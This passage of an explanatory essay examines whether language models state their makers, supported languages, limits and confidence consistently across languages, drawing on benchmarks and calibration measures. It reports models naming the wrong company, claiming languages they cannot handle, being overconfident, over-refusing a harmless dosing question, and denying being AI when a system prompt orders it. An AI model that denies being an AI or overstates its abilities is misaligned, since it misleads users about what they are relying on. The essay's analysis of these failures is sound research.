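# Do language models describe their own limits consistently across languages?

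## What a model says about its limits, and why language might change it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them in dozens of languages. A self-description is anything a model says or signals about its identity, abilities, limits or certainty, such as which company built it or what it will not help with. A self-description should ideally stay true when the user switches language, but the way developers build models does not guarantee this.

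Take a mother in Mombasa whose two-year-old has a fever. She wants to know how much paracetamol to give, and she could type the question in English or in Swahili. Besides the dose, the reply may tell her something about the assistant. It may state an ability ("I can answer medical questions in Swahili"). It may add a caveat, a statement that limits the answer, such as "I am not a doctor". It may decline to give a dose. Or it may give one and signal doubt with a hedge, a word or phrase like "I think" or "maybe". (A strengthener, such as "definitely", does the opposite.)

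What she does next depends a good deal on these additions. She may take the child to a clinic if the reply includes a caveat, but give medicine at home if it contains only a number. If the assistant hedges in English and not in Swahili, the child's treatment could depend on which language she used. She couldn't notice the difference, because she sees only one of the two replies.

### How one model comes to handle many languages

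Developers pre-train a model on a large scale and then post-train it on curated data, as Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) outline in *English is Not All You Need*. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Each poor prediction leads to a tiny correction of its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. OpenAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the text for that model exceeds ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the same parameters for every language, so what it learns about fevers from English text can improve its answers in Swahili.

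What a model says about its limits often has to change with the language, because the supply of text is very uneven. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that feeds many models, is about 42.6% English and 0.01% Swahili, according to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026). It has thousands of times as much English as Swahili, although more than 100 million people speak Swahili. Researchers call English a high-resource language and Swahili a low-resource one, referring only to how much text is available for training.

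The training data developers use can lean further towards English than the web does. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the mix of languages for several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted the languages. English made up a much larger share than it does in Common Crawl. For Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta and one of the few with published figures, English made up about 90% of the documents.

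Nobody outside the companies can do the same calculation for the leading commercial models. OpenAI describes the text for GPT-6 Astra as multilingual "with strong English coverage" but gives no share for any language. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names English, Chinese, French and Spanish among the languages with many speakers, and Basque, Breton and Korean among those with lower volumes, but it doesn't give shares either. The web's proportions are a rough guide at best, since OpenAI also uses other models to write more training text in languages where it is scarce.

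Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers show it example conversations and reward the kinds of replies they prefer. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model what to refuse and how to caution users. Most public safety training material is in English, 113 of 144 datasets according to a count cited in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026).

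Some self-descriptions come even later, from the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a passage from Claude's system prompt that describes the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 and their return in July. It notes that these events happened after the model's training data ended, so the passage is the model's only source for them.

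Each of these steps could lead a model to describe its limits differently in different languages. Pre-training gives the model more knowledge in some languages than in others, so the same confident tone may be justified in English but not in Swahili. The model also learns from pre-training how people express doubt in each language. When a language has little text, much of that text may be translated and keep English ways of expressing doubt.

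Nobody can tell from the English post-training examples alone what triggers a habit the model has learned. Suppose it has learned from them to write "I am not a doctor" when someone asks about medicine for a child. If the topic triggers the caveat, it will appear in Swahili too, but if English phrasing triggers it, it may disappear. When behaviour learned in one language carries over to another, this is called transfer. More transfer is usually better for caveats and refusals, but it can be worse for statements of ability. A model that has learned to say "I can help with that" in English, where it usually can, may keep saying so in a language where it usually can't.

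A system prompt carries a smaller version of the same risk, because the model may have to apply a notice written in English to a question asked in Swahili.

### Three standards

The obvious test is to ask the same question in two languages and compare the answers. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) defines cross-lingual consistency in roughly this way, as giving compatible or equivalent output for the same query in different languages. Novikova and colleagues also point out that a model can be consistent and factually wrong. For example, a model that names the wrong developer in twelve languages is consistent. If its developer corrects only the English answer, accuracy rises but consistency falls, and most people would call that an improvement. Matching answers are therefore worth having only for statements that ought to match, and there are several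 kinds of self-description.

A model should give the same answers in every language about facts that don't depend on the language of the question, such as who made it, which tools it can use in a given product and when its training data ends. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for GPT-6 Astra's data, so if that model answered "August 2026" in English and "some time in 2024" in Swahili, the Swahili answer would be false. Claims about ability can reasonably differ between languages, even when the cutoff date is the same. A training set that runs to August may contain plenty of English news from that summer and hardly any Swahili news, so "I am well informed about events this summer" may be fair in English but not in Swahili.

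A model's claims about its abilities should match its measured abilities. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* lists models' scores on Global-MMLU, a broad knowledge test that covers 42 languages, as percentages of each model's English score.

| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 87.0% |

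Suppose two people ask Haiku 5.5, one in Spanish and one in Yoruba, "Do you answer as well in this language as you do in English?" The model should give them different answers. "Yes, about as well" is close to the truth in Spanish but misleading in Yoruba, where the model's score is 87% of its English score. If it got 80 of every 100 English questions right (an invented figure), it would get about 70 right in Yoruba, or ten more wrong. "No, noticeably worse" would mislead the person asking in Spanish. For Fable 5.2, a single reply would be much closer to accurate in both languages, so how much the answer should vary depends on the model as well as the language.

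The words "this language" matter in that example because they refer to a different language each time. If both people had asked "How good is your Yoruba?", the correct answer would be the same whichever language they used.

A knowledge test is also only a proxy for what the mother in Mombasa needs. It does not show whether the assistant can write clear Swahili about a sick child or understand how she describes the symptoms. Anthropic ran the test at the models' highest effort setting, which a quick chat may not use. A model that claimed "99% of my English ability in Swahili" based on the table would be claiming too much, because the standard concerns the ability relevant to the claim.

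Expressions of doubt need a looser rule, since languages do not line up word for word. Here the wording may vary as long as readers draw the same conclusion. English "I think it's every six hours" might become "Nadhani ni kila saa sita" in Swahili, which is a fair literal translation. Whether it is a good one depends on the people reading it. Say that six in ten English readers would check the interval with a pharmacist before acting. If about six in ten Swahili readers would do the same, the two sentences are equivalent in the sense that counts. If only three in ten would, the Swahili needs a stronger hedge, even though a dictionary finds nothing wrong with it. (These figures are invented as well.)

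This rule applies only to sentences meant to express the same degree of doubt. Where the model is less reliable in Swahili, its Swahili answers should leave readers less sure.

### Language and locale

Country matters as well as language. *Language Tags and Locale Identifiers for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C, defines a locale as an identifier for a set of international preferences, usually a language and possibly a region. In software, French is "fr" and Canadian French is "fr-CA". The difference affects a question about fever, because a parent in Montreal buys *acétaminophène* and dials 911 in an emergency, while a parent in Lyon buys the same drug as *paracétamol* and dials 15.

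A caveat that tells both parents to call the same number is therefore wrong for one of them, even though both are reading French. Facts about a model that seem fixed can also vary by country. If a company offers web search in one country but not in another, "I can search the web" is true only in the first. To compare two languages fairly, researchers need to keep the country and the product the same, or they may attribute a difference to language when it has another cause.

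### Declining for two different reasons

Suppose the assistant gives the mother no dose. It might reply "I can't advise on giving medicine to children" or "I can't work out a dose without knowing the child's weight." These are different reasons, but both replies open with "I can't", and in Swahili both could open with "Siwezi".

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety refusals from abstentions. In a safety refusal, the model declines a harmful or disallowed request for safety reasons, even when it could comply. In an abstention, it declines to answer because it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, perhaps because evidence is missing, the question is underspecified or rests on a false premise, or the model doesn't know enough. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built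 around unanswerable questions, include typical wordings such as "I don't know" and "I am not sure". By these definitions, the reply about the child's weight is a sensible abstention. The reply about medicine for children is a refusal, and since a parent's question about paracetamol is harmless, it is an over-refusal.

The 2024 survey *Know Your Limits* uses "abstention" both for admitting ignorance and for refusing requests that conflict with human values. This broad meaning suits measuring how often a model withholds an answer. Comparisons between languages work better with the narrower meaning, admitting ignorance, because the two behaviours ought to respond differently to a change of language. A dangerous request is just as dangerous in translation, so the refusal rate should stay the same. Knowledge can differ by language, so a model that says "I don't know" more often in Yoruba than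 in English may be describing its knowledge correctly. A single count of declined questions would not show whether a difference between languages was a possible fault or an accurate report.

The mix-up hurts users too. A mother who takes "Siwezi" for a prohibition may give up, but if she knew the assistant lacked one piece of information, she could supply it.

### Calibration, with ten answers

Doubt is useful when it tracks error, and the name for this is calibration: the match between how confident a model appears and how often it is right. Suppose an assistant answers ten health questions and says each time that it is 80% sure. If eight answers are right, its confidence fits its record. If five are right, it is overconfident; if all ten are, it is underconfident. In symbols, a model is well calibrated when, for every level of confidence $p$,

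$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that is right half the time and gives each answer 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it isn't much help to someone asking how to treat a fever.

The same idea applies to confidence expressed in words, with a simpler measure. The overconfidence rate is the share of wrong answers among those that contain a strengthener. If six of ten Swahili answers contain "bila shaka" ("without doubt") and two of those six are wrong, the rate is one third.

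The equation above has to hold within each language separately, because pooling results across languages can hide errors. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions in English and the same ten in Swahili, claiming 80% confidence in every answer. It gets nine right in English and seven in Swahili. Its pooled accuracy is sixteen out of twenty, or 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, even though it was underconfident in English and overconfident in Swahili.

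Ten answers can illustrate the idea, but they are far too few to test a model. An assistant that is right 80% of the time will, by chance, get seven or fewer out of ten about one time in three. With a hundred questions, it would get seventy or fewer right only about one time in a hundred.

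## Asking models directly which languages they speak and who made them

The simplest way to study a model's self-description is to ask for one and then check it. Claims about languages and makers are good ones to start with because both can be checked. A researcher can test a claim about writing Welsh by asking the model for some Welsh, and can compare a claim about the model's maker with public information about which company released it.

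### Lists of supported languages

Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, asked five models which languages they support, using 20 English wordings. The researchers always requested a list with ISO codes, the standard abbreviations such as "sw" for Swahili. Some wordings were plain requests, and in one the researchers said the list was for procurement. All five models answered every time.

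Developers don't publish complete lists of the languages their models speak, so Mukherjee and colleagues asked each model to write a sentence in every language it had listed. They then ran each sentence through GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text, and counted the language as confirmed if the result matched the claim.

| Model | Languages in all 20 lists | Languages in at least one list | Confirmed languages | Long texts in the right language (14 lowest-resource languages) |
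|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 187 | 134 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 187 | 140 | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 18 | 17 | 89.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 183 | 134 | 69.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7 | 41 | 35 | 76.5% |

A single query to Llama 4 Maverick could return a list of one supported language or of 183. The longest lists are about as long as the ISO standard's list of two-letter language codes, which has a little over 180 entries. Some models may have recited the standard because the prompt asked for codes.

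The "all 20 lists" column counts only languages that appear in every list, so one poor answer can sharply lower a model's score even if its typical answer is much better. Llama 4 Maverick scores 1 because at least one of its replies named only English. In a second group of five smaller models, three had no language common to all their lists, partly because some replies contained no readable list.

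Checking the sentences lowered every model's total, by 53 languages for GPT-5.4. GlotLID probably caused some of this drop. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on 2,010 genuine sentences in 201 languages, it gave exactly the right code for 81.4% of the sentences. It sometimes labels a dialect where the list has a broader language, which may be why Albanian is missing from Claude Opus 4.6's confirmed languages, although the model translated an Albanian sentence correctly. The check is also lenient in one way, since most people mean more by "supporting" a language than writing one recognisable sentence in it.

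The number of languages a model listed was a poor guide to what it could do. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never named more than 18 languages, but it was the best of the five models at staying in the requested language when writing longer texts in the lowest-resource languages. GPT-5.4 claimed ten times as many languages and did worse. Gemini claimed too little relative to its measured ability.

All 20 wordings were in English, so the results show how much the claims vary with wording in one language, but not whether asking in Swahili would produce a different list. Anyone comparing languages would first need to know how large that variation is.

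### Asking about one language at a time

Mukherjee and colleagues asked each model whether it could "write or speak" a named language and told it to reply only yes or no. They used only languages in which that model had already written a recognisable sentence, so the right answer was always yes. GPT-5.4 said yes 99.5% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 95.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 88.9%, Qwen 3.5 70.0% and Llama 4 Maverick 64.0%.

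A model that said yes to every question would have scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's high score doesn't by itself show self-knowledge. Including a few invented languages in the questions would have shown whether it knew which languages it speaks or just tended to say yes.

The models did worse when they had to name the language of a sentence, scoring between 55.7% and 73.9%. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that models claim languages they cannot reliably recognise. They may be right, but part of the difficulty may have been remembering codes. The prompt asked for a two-letter code, and some languages don't have one. Asturian has only the three-letter "ast".

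The paper also lists cases in which a model said it couldn't write or speak a language and then translated from it. Llama 4 Maverick answered no for Welsh, then correctly translated "Wyt ti'n byw yma?" as "Do you live here?". Claude Opus 4.6 answered no for Bugis, a language of Indonesia, then translated a Bugis sentence about a child starting school. These translations don't necessarily contradict the models' answers, because the models were asked about writing or speaking, and translating into English requires only reading. Mukherjee and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss Mirandese, a small language of Portugal, which a model might understand well but write badly.

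Two of the cases are even weaker evidence of false denials. GPT-5.4 seemed to deny knowing Tagalog when asked whether it could write or speak "Q34057", a database code for the language, so "no" was a reasonable reply. Qwen 3.5 said no to Banjar and then translated a supposed Banjar sentence, but that sentence is also ordinary Indonesian, so the model may not have needed Banjar to translate it. The yes/no scores are better evidence because they concern languages the model had written.

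### What models did when they could decline

A model can also reveal a limit by declining a task. Mukherjee and colleagues gave the same five models tasks in 203 languages, including English. The models wrote short stories, held practice conversations with a language learner, translated to and from English, and wrote Python code from descriptions in each language. The story and translation prompts included an instruction to reply "unable to perform this task" if the model could not do it.

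Across these tasks, the models usually attempted more than 94% of requests, and often more than 98%. Only the open-weight models regularly declined the short writing tasks. Most of the stories and conversations were at least in the requested language, but the quality of other work varied much more.

The researchers graded translations with chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its characters and words overlap with a human translation. GPT-5.4 did best, with 45.5 into English and 35.4 out of it. The other models scored between 24 and 31. These scores are averages over about 200 languages, so even the low ones mix fluent translations with very poor ones.

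The code is easier to judge because it either passes its tests or fails them. GPT-5.4 produced valid Python 99.4% of the time, but only 76.0% of its programs matched the description. Nearly a quarter of its programs were therefore valid but did the wrong thing, and a user who can't read Python would see no sign of the error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 99.5% and 85.5%.

Language doesn't explain every failure, since models also write faulty programs when the description is in English. Mukherjee and colleagues translated their prompt templates by machine, and an automatic quality check gave lower scores to the translations in low-resource languages. Some were bad enough that a person might also have misread them. Prompt quality was only modestly linked to success, so poor prompts probably explain a small part of the gap.

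The low rate of declining is hard to reconcile with the yes/no answers. When asked directly, Llama 4 Maverick said it did not speak many of the languages, yet it usually attempted the work when given a task. The attempt matters more to users, because someone who asks for a translation into Bugis will probably never ask whether the model speaks Bugis, and will have only the translation to judge by. Mukherjee and colleagues want developers to publish a list of supported languages with each model version, and to have models decline in languages where they are too weak.

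### Who made you?

Asking a model who made it avoids most of these difficulties. The question has one right answer, which doesn't depend on how well the model writes the language, so the model should give the same answer in every language.

Models were misidentifying themselves in some languages from early on. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected examples such as Google's Gemini Pro calling itself Wenxin, the Chinese company Baidu's model, when users asked in Chinese. They then tested 27 models with 77 questions about identity, asking American models in Chinese and Chinese models in English. Seven models gave false answers about their identity. Because they stopped testing each model at its first error, the study didn't measure how often models made such errors.

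ZenMux's *Data Explorer* has a much larger set of results, with 50,700 answers from 48 models from many vendors. Each model answered "Who are you?" 100 or 110 times in each of ten languages. ZenMux sells access to models from many companies, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare, though no obvious reason to favour one language over another.

Overall, 84.5% of answers gave the right identity, 8.2% named a different company, and about 7.4% gave no usable name because the model declined to answer or said something like "I'm an AI". The table shows the share of right answers for all 48 models together and for three that behave very differently.

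| Language | All 48 models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Tencent Hy3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 90.7% | 67.3% | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| Traditional Chinese | 88.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 64.5% |
| English | 87.6% | 100% | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| German | 85.4% | 100% | 96.4% | 21.8% |
| Spanish | 83.8% | 93.6% | 96.4% | 5.5% |
| Portuguese | 83.2% | 95.5% | 85.5% | 1.8% |
| Japanese | 82.1% | 100% | 70.9% | 19.1% |
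| French | 81.3% | 100% | 87.3% | 0.9% |
| Russian | 81.1% | 100% | 81.8% | 45.5% |
| Korean | 80.7% | 100% | 100% | 5.5% |

In the combined figures, the best and worst languages are only ten points apart. English ranks only third, perhaps because 28 of the 48 models come from Chinese companies. Individual models vary far more across languages. Tencent's Hy3-preview named its maker correctly in 98.2% of its Simplified Chinese answers but in only one of its 110 French answers.

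Sixteen of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Meta's Muse Wonder, were right every time in all ten languages. With 100 correct answers out of 100 in a language, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is clearly better than Opus 4.8's result in Simplified Chinese. Newer models are not always more accurate. DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 96.6% of the time, but its successor, V4.1 Flash, was right only 8.4% of the time.

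### Wrong names and missing names

Wrong names and missing names should be counted separately, because a wrong answer about the maker can mislead someone in a way that a missing name does not. GPT-5.5 correctly named OpenAI in all 110 Korean answers but in only about two thirds of the English ones. ZenMux recorded no wrong names for GPT-5.5 in any language, so the remaining English answers named no maker at all.

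Claude Opus 4.8 named another company, nearly always DeepSeek, in roughly 31 of its 1,100 answers. It missed the right answer in 36 of its 110 Simplified Chinese answers and in about 13 of the 990 answers in the other nine languages. The published figures do not break the wrong names down by language, but even if all 13 misses in the other languages were wrong names, at least about 18 must have come from Simplified Chinese.

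MiniMax M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, identified its maker correctly every time in nine languages but was wrong in 41 of 110 French answers (37%). It named Anthropic 40 times and OpenAI once, which accounts for all 41 errors, so every wrong answer credited another company.

A few models account for most failures of both kinds. Hy3-preview, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LongCat-2.5-preview and Doubao Seed 2.0 Code produced about two thirds of the wrong names. Three models from inclusionAI, a laboratory linked to the Chinese company Ant Group, produced about 60% of the answers without a usable name. Adding or removing a handful of models would change the ranking of languages, so the combined column is a poor guide to how any particular assistant will answer.

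Li and colleagues surveyed 208 people about their reactions to various errors and found that trust fell further when a model got its own identity wrong than when it made logical mistakes. A user given the wrong name may also consult the wrong company's privacy policy.

### Why a model takes another company's name

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. Within hours, users reported that it had called itself Qwen, the name of Alibaba's models, when they asked it in Chinese what model it was. Gjorgjievski (2026) collected the reports in *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, a post on the blog of Kilo, a company that makes AI coding tools. Some users got the answer Qwen, some DeepSeek and some Claude. One user got the right answer by asking in English.

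Gjorgjievski thinks training text is the most likely cause. The Chinese web contains many examples of Qwen introducing itself, in documentation, sample conversations and posts by users. A model trained on enough of them may answer a short Chinese question about its identity by calling itself Qwen. Post-training is supposed to teach the model to give its own name instead, but it may work better in some languages than in others.

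Results in the two forms of written Chinese support this account. "Who are you?" is 你是谁 in the simplified characters of mainland China and 你是誰 in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong, a difference of one character. Opus 4.8 answered correctly 67.3% of the time in simplified characters and 99.1% of the time in traditional ones. Mainland models are far more prominent in simplified text, which would explain the gap. A general weakness in Chinese would not explain it, because the model presumably knows both forms about equally well.

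The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are a weaker hint of the same kind. It did not answer correctly in 18 French responses, and it called itself a model from the French company Mistral in about 18 responses overall. The counts are similar, but the data don't show whether these are the same responses.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, was the explanation that caused most of the excitement. Only a few months earlier, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of doing this to Claude. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), Anthropic said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Some users concluded from the Qwen answers that Anthropic had been copying too.

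Gjorgjievski replies that a distilled model would probably fail in the same way every time, whereas Opus 4.8 gave several different names. But a distilled model could also fail inconsistently. If a developer used another model's answers only for Chinese, the wrong name would appear only in Chinese, and later training could hide it in most replies. Nor does consistency prove distillation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named OpenAI in 77.1% of its answers, but OpenAI's products are so prominent online that training on ordinary web text might have the same effect.

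The wrong names also don't match the accusations very well. Of the companies Anthropic accused, Moonshot has a model that was right every time in ZenMux's data, and DeepSeek's models hardly ever named Anthropic, except for V4 Pro, which did so in 7.3% of answers. MiniMax M3 is the most suggestive case because it named Anthropic so often in French. Even so, the names alone can't show that its developer copied Claude's answers and removed the name in nine languages, because the model may instead have been trained on a lot of French text by or about Claude.

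Li and colleagues tried to settle the question for earlier models by comparing how they write. They measured the mix of nouns, verbs and other kinds of words in the models' answers to the same questions. Versions of one model had similar mixes, and the models with mistaken identities had different ones, so the researchers concluded that the models were making things up and were not copies. This is good evidence against a company putting its own label on someone else's model, but much weaker evidence against distillation, because a model could pick up a name from training on some of another model's answers and still have its own style.

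A third possible cause is a missing system prompt. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a reply explains that models often guess their identity from training data unless the system prompt states it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation. It compared models on their companies' public websites with models reached through the companies' APIs. The websites appeared to include a statement of the model's identity, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave confused answers about its identity when reached through the API. People may therefore see far fewer wrong names in a company's own app than in other software that uses the same model.

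However, a missing prompt can't by itself explain the differences between languages, because it is missing whether the question is in English or Chinese. Without a prompt, the model's answer reflects what it has learned, and that can vary by language.

The same reasoning applies to the company that hosts the model. Some people who got the answer "Qwen" may have bought access from a reseller that secretly passed their questions to a cheaper model, as several commenters suspected. But one user reported the same answer from Anthropic's official service, and ZenMux lists Anthropic as the host for its Opus 4.8 tests in all ten languages. A dishonest host would also have had to swap the model mainly for questions in simplified characters. Hosting is a more serious problem when comparing one model with another, because ZenMux reached some OpenAI models through OpenAI and others through Microsoft's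 Azure.

Someone who suspects a swap can get better evidence from a model's other habits than from the name it gives. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to ordinary questions. Its method recognised all ten of the open-weight models tested on the hosting service DeepInfra. In another test, a system prompt told each of 14 models that it was "Ava, a friendly assistant". With 31 questions asked four times each, the method still picked the right model from 94 candidates 91% of the time.

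The best explanation is that training text causes the differences between languages and uneven post-training affects how often they appear. The evidence does not rule out distillation as one source of that text. ByteDance's Doubao models show how much the developer's later choices matter. The Lite and Pro versions of Doubao Seed 2.0 were right every time in all ten languages, while the Code version was right in 97.3% of Simplified Chinese answers and 10.0% of French ones. Spark, an early model from another Chinese company, iFlytek, once appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, but by the time Li and colleagues tested it, it answered every identity question with the same correct introduction.

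### Admitting to being an AI

Models answer much more consistently across languages when asked whether they are an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a test from the UK AI Security Institute, gave 17 text models a role such as a bank's customer service agent. It asked them directly whether they were human or AI, using questions that people had written in English, French, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. A reply counted as honest only if the model clearly said it was an AI.

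The rate ranged from 8% for the least open model to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in the results, the choice of model for 18%, and language for only 1–3%. Two people who asked in the same language but phrased the question differently could easily get answers that differed more than those given to two people who asked in French and Hindi.

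Part of the contrast with company names may arise because the researchers measured the general effect of language across all models. If one model does badly in Chinese and another in English, as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did with their makers' names, the two effects partly cancel out. All five languages also have many speakers and, with the possible exception of Hindi, plenty of training text. Results for Yoruba or Bugis might differ.

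Another reason may be the training text. Assistants may call themselves Qwen in Chinese text and ChatGPT in English text, but they say they are AI in both. A model that copies either introduction will name the wrong maker but still correctly say that it is AI.

Instructions from the company deploying the model had a far larger effect than language. When the system prompt included the sentence "Never say you are AI", even the models that had done best admitted being AI only 3–27% of the time. *RealityTest* also found that Claude Opus 4.6 admitted it nearly 90% of the time when given no role, but less than 5% of the time with that instruction.

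### Claims that these tests leave out

None of these sources tests what models say in different languages about internet access, memory, tools or the date their training data ends. These claims may matter more to users than claims about which company made the model. Someone who wrongly believes an assistant has searched the web may mistake an old answer for a current one.

Most claims a model makes about its limits are harder to check than its maker's name, because the right answer can depend on the product and, for memory, on whether the user has turned the feature on. The training cut-off date would be the easiest to check first, since it stays the same wherever the model runs. Answers about it are also likely to contain the kind of error that affects names, because training text includes many cut-off dates stated by older assistants.

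## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy in each language

If a model answers a question about dosing with "I'm 90% sure it's every six hours," the answer is a claim about the model as well as the medicine. To check such claims, researchers need many questions with known answers in each language and a numerical measure of the model's confidence. The four common ways to get that number can give different results for the same answer.

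### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Before a model writes anything, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can look up the probabilities of the letters A to D and ignore the rest. If $\ell_k$ is the logarithm of the probability of letter $k$, its rescaled probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}+e^{\ell_C}+e^{\ell_D}}.$$

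The letter with the highest $p_k$ counts as the answer, and that $p_k$ as the confidence. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 54%, the other three letters a total of 36%, and tokens that aren't answers the remaining 10%. Its confidence in A is 54/90, or 60%. Users never see these probabilities, and many commercial services don't give them to developers either.

Researchers can also ask the same question several times. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the replies vary, and if seven out of ten replies are B, the confidence in B is 70%. This works with any model but takes ten times as much computation as asking once.

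The other two methods use the confidence that the model states. Researchers ask it to add to its answer either a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", which they then have to convert to a number. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) converts each phrase by matching it to similar ones that native speakers had rated.

People rarely ask an assistant for a percentage, so the mother in Mombasa will probably see only worded doubt.

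### Three measures, with an example in two languages

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example 50–60% and 60–70%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, and $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$. An ECE of 0.2 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average.

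AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

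$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for the Brier score and ECE, and higher is better for AUROC.

A hypothetical assistant answers the same 20 questions in English and Swahili. In each language, it states 90% confidence in ten answers and 60% in the other ten.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of ten at 90% | 9 | 7 |
| Right answers out of ten at 60% | 6 | 3 |
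| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.275 |

In Swahili, stated confidence is 20 points too high in one bin and 30 points too high in the other. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. The AUROC is the same in both languages because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well. Someone who knew this could read "90%" as 70% and "60%" as 30% in Swahili, which would bring the ECE to zero. Relabelling like this can't raise the AUROC, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

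ECE can also make a model's stated confidence look more informative than it is. If the assistant had said "75%" for every English answer, its ECE would still be zero, because it got 15 of 20 right, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5 and its Brier score would worsen to 0.188.

### English usually comes out ahead

Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on factual questions in several languages. In all of them, the model expressed too much confidence, and its accuracy fell sharply in the lower-resource ones. In Hindi and Amharic, it was wrong more often but didn't hedge.

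*MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares models' confidence across five languages using token probabilities, stated percentages and the model's judgment of its own answer. The table shows averages over these methods and four sets of translated questions for GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1.

| Language | GPT-3.5 ECE | GPT-3.5 AUROC | Llama 3.1 ECE | Llama 3.1 AUROC |
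|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| French | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Chinese | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Thai | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

These results look a lot like the invented example. AUROC hardly varies by language, while ECE is mostly lowest in English, although Llama 3.1 did just as well in French. But on questions that Xue and colleagues wrote about the culture, society and geography of a particular country, the models were most accurate, and their confidence most informative, in that country's language.

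Terranova and colleagues tested a much larger set of 23 model variants from five open-weight families (Qwen3.5, Aya Expanse, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and EuroLLM), ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. The questions came from a smaller edition of Global-MMLU, and the researchers chose ones that need no knowledge of a particular culture.

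English had the best average on every measure. Its lead in ECE, Brier score and accuracy was statistically significant over every language except French. English could still be better than French on those three measures, by a margin too small for the test to detect. In AUROC, English was significantly ahead of French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese, but not German or Hindi.

The English advantage has therefore lasted from GPT-3.5 to much newer models. The newer study also examines repeated answers and worded doubt, and it finds some English advantage in AUROC too, where Xue and colleagues saw hardly any. It provides less evidence about low-resource languages, because all seven of its languages have plenty of text, whereas Krause and colleagues included Amharic.

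### Which reading of confidence is best?

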